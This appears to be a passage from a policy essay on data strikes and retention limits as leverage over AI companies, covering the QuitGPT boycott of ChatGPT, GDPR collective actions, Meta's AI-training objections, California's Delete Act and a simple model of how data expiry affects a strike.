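In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026), written for people who use AI products, Vincent accepts that growing training sets have made mass strikes harder. One person's data may noticeably change a model's accuracy in a dataset of ten people, but can't in a dataset of ten million. He sees more promise in small groups that hold rare data. As companies apply general models to more specialised fields, they increasingly depend on people who can judge whether the answers are right, and some fields may have only about ten real experts.

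He thinks that data for evaluating models could give people especially strong leverage in the short term. A company can train a model on billions of web pages and still not know whether the model handles a rare disease correctly. The few doctors who can write reliable test questions could refuse or ask for better terms. The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal to run its secret test questions on Claude Fable 5, described earlier, is a small example. The foundation was one of many customers that objected to Anthropic's retention rule, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs.

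Vincent's argument is plausible, but he does not measure how much such groups could win. His argument also gives little support to retention limits. A set of medical test questions may contain no personal data, in which case the GDPR's storage limit would not apply and the experts would have to rely on contracts and secrecy. The limit does cover people such as ordinary chatbot users, but they mostly supply data that is plentiful.

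### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, began in early February 2026. Its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration agency's use of a tool built on an OpenAI model. The campaign grew much larger in late February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused to.

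The campaign's own figures rose quickly, but they counted different things. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported 17,000 pledges by people who had cancelled or said they would. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reported 700,000 pledges and noted that nobody had verified the number. By early March the campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, which according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* included people who had only shared a message or registered on its website. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gave a later figure of 2.5 million, which was similarly broad.

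The newsletter article *Raving Against the Machine* goes further and says the campaign got more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions. That would be about 8% of OpenAI's paying subscribers, who number roughly 50 million according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* At $20 a month each, those cancellations would have cost OpenAI nearly $1 billion a year. No published measurement shows a loss that large, and the newsletter probably counted supporters as cancellations.

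Independent estimates do show a strong reaction in the first few days. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites data from the market research company Sensor Tower showing that nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app on 28 February as on the day before. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

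The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% that Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday, but part of this was probably an ordinary weekend dip, because they were down only 2% on the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3% on the Monday. Lee also notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

The longer-term evidence is mixed. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls were about five times their year-earlier level in March and more than twice that level in April. Some of this increase would be expected because the app had gained many users in between. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth in consumer use over the same quarter but gives no user totals. Competition was also hurting ChatGPT before the Pentagon deal. In December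 2025, visits to its website fell 5.6% while visits to Gemini's rose 28%, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI kept the contract but made a concession. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company should not have rushed the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens (eWeek, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*). It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed, because OpenAI's own employees were also pressing it to explain the deal.

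Any effect the boycott had probably came through revenue and reputation. Even 2.5 million people would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. By the formula above, losing all of their data would raise the model's error by about 0.03%. Most of them probably left their data behind, since uninstalling the app does not delete the chats. With a one-year retention limit, their chats from before the boycott would have been gone by March 2027, but the loss would have made little difference to OpenAI.

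The financial pressure was also modest. The Algorithmic Bridge estimated that OpenAI would lose $10 million a month if 10 million people left, 5% of them subscribers. Over a year, that is about 0.4% of the $30 billion in revenue OpenAI was aiming for in 2026.

### Legal ways to act together

The GDPR gives the rights to erasure and objection to individuals, so a union of chatbot users can't simply order an operator to delete all its members' data. Article 80 partly makes up for this by letting people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a supervisory authority or go to court on their behalf, and to claim compensation if national law allows. Member states may also let such organisations complain and sue without anyone's authorisation. In 2022, the CJEU confirmed in a case against Meta that German law could give consumer associations this power.

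The EU's directive on representative actions, which has applied since June 2023, adds a way to seek court orders and compensation collectively, including for breaches of the GDPR. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can by itself count as damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate in a case about data scraped from Facebook. At that rate, a successful claim for a million people would cost a company €100 million. A group that found an operator keeping data past its deadline might threaten it more effectively with a lawsuit than with a strike, as long as the group could prove the breach and the damage.

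Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts shows how differently complaints and individual objections can work. In June 2024, noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and about a week later Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In April 2025, Meta said it would go ahead and gave users until 26 May to object before training began. Consumer groups urged people to object, and Meta said it would honour the objections. But an objection covered only what that person had posted, so Meta could still train on a friend's public post about her.

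A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training on users' posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025. In a preliminary assessment, it found that Meta's legitimate interest in the training outweighed users' interests. One of its reasons was that users could avoid the training by objecting or making their posts private.

The right to object thus helped Meta win, because an easy opt-out makes it harder to argue that an operator is imposing something on everyone, even if few people use it. Meta does not appear to have published the number of objections, so organisers can't tell how close they came to withdrawing a meaningful share of the posts. By contrast, one organisation's complaints had helped delay the training by almost a year.

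California has made individual deletion requests much easier to combine. Under its Delete Act of 2023, residents can use a single state website to tell every registered data broker to delete their information. Data brokers are companies that sell personal data about people who are not their customers. The website opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests in August. They must check for new requests at least every 45 days and face fines of $200 a day for each request they ignore.

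After the first deletion, brokers must also delete any new information about the person at least every 45 days, so one request to the website works much like a short retention limit for that person. The law shows how a government could organise mass deletion, but it exempts much public information and does not cover what a company collects from its own users, such as OpenAI's chats or Netflix's viewing histories.

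### What strikers give up

A strike is hard to sustain if strikers must give up personal recommendations, as they did in the film simulations. They could withhold only some of their data, but a strike that is easier on them is also likely to hurt the operator less. The experiments by Biega and colleagues described earlier suggest that a recommender can do nearly as well with 15 of a person's ratings as with all of them.

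Chatbot users have less to lose. Many can opt out of training on their chats and still get the same answers, and Vincent's guide advises everyone to opt out by default. Switching chatbots is also fairly easy, because most of the data is plain text that users can export. Only 17.6% of the people surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) relied on a single AI assistant. Vincent warns that companies may try to keep users from leaving with features such as memory, though he expects capable AI agents to help people move their data out.

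Free riding remains a problem even when a strike is easy to join. If a strike wins better privacy terms for everyone, people who kept supplying data benefit as much as those who stopped. The operator can also weaken a strike by offering individuals something in return for their data, such as a cheaper subscription.

### Replacing the strikers' data

An operator facing a strike can buy data elsewhere or generate it with a model. Vincent expects AI companies to use licensed data, partnerships and synthetic data to depend less on the public. He thinks leverage will then move to whoever holds scarce data rather than disappear.

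Retention limits may give leverage to platforms rather than to the people who produced the data. When Reddit licenses its users' posts to an AI company, Reddit negotiates the price and receives the money. A retention limit could strengthen Reddit's position, since a customer that had to delete its copy would need to buy access again. The users would gain only if they had leverage over Reddit.

Synthetic data replaces real data better in some areas than in others. A model can write new mathematics problems and check the answers, but it can't work out from old data which film people enjoyed last night. Synthetic text can also carry the value of deleted data into the next model, which for strikers is another form of data laundering. Strikers would do best to withhold records of recent events and current preferences, which are hard to synthesize. But such data loses its value quickly, so a retention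 limit adds little to the strike's effect.

### What expiry adds to a strike

Automatic expiry can help a group bargain only by making its threat to withhold new data more serious. Expiry is not bargaining in itself, because nobody makes a demand and the operator can't get its data back by agreeing to one.

How much it helps depends on whether strikers would otherwise have their old data erased. Suppose a share *p* of users strikes, and a share *d* of the strikers also get their old data erased. Under a retention period of *T* years, the operator's archive after *t* years is smaller than it would have been by

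*p* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *t*/*T*)

until the loss levels off at *p*. Without a limit, if the operator already had *A* years of data when the strike began, the loss is

*p* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *t*/(*A* + *t*))

Suppose a tenth of users strike for a year, a fifth of the strikers have their data erased, and the operator already has ten years of records. The operator's archive ends up 2.7% smaller than it would have been without the strike if there is no retention limit, and 10% smaller if records expire after one year. If all the strikers had their data erased, the loss would be 10% in both cases, and expiry would add nothing to the strike's effect.

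In practice many people don't bother to request erasure. The former Grindr users mentioned earlier mostly left their accounts and data behind, and the people who uninstalled ChatGPT probably did much the same. Someone who requests erasure has to identify herself to the company, meet one of the legal grounds in Article 17 and perhaps wait up to three months. Under a retention limit, she only has to stop supplying data. The company also gets no list of strikers, which could matter to people who fear losing an account they need for work. But erasure can remove years of data at once, while data under a retention limit stays until its retention period ends.

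A retention limit also gives organisers a date to work towards. A union whose labour contract ends in June knows when the employer will need a new agreement, even though the expiry itself doesn't raise anyone's pay. If an operator had to delete its chats after a year, a group could announce that its members would refuse to let the company train on their chats from a certain day unless it met their terms, and both sides could work out how much data would be left each month. Most operators delete on a rolling basis, though, so they would lose the data gradually rather than on a single date.

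The most direct way to turn expiry into bargaining power would be to let people trade longer retention for something they want. Anthropic came close when it let users choose between five years and 30 days, but each user decided alone and the company set the terms. An association could tell its members to refuse the longer period until Anthropic offered, say, a share of revenue or a promise about how it would use the models. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 already recognises data cooperatives, which can negotiate terms for their members before the members agree to share data.

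A cooperative would still have trouble selling longer retention at a good price. Under the GDPR, each member would have to consent personally and could withdraw that consent at any time. A company that paid to keep the data for five years could not be sure of keeping it that long, and would probably offer less.
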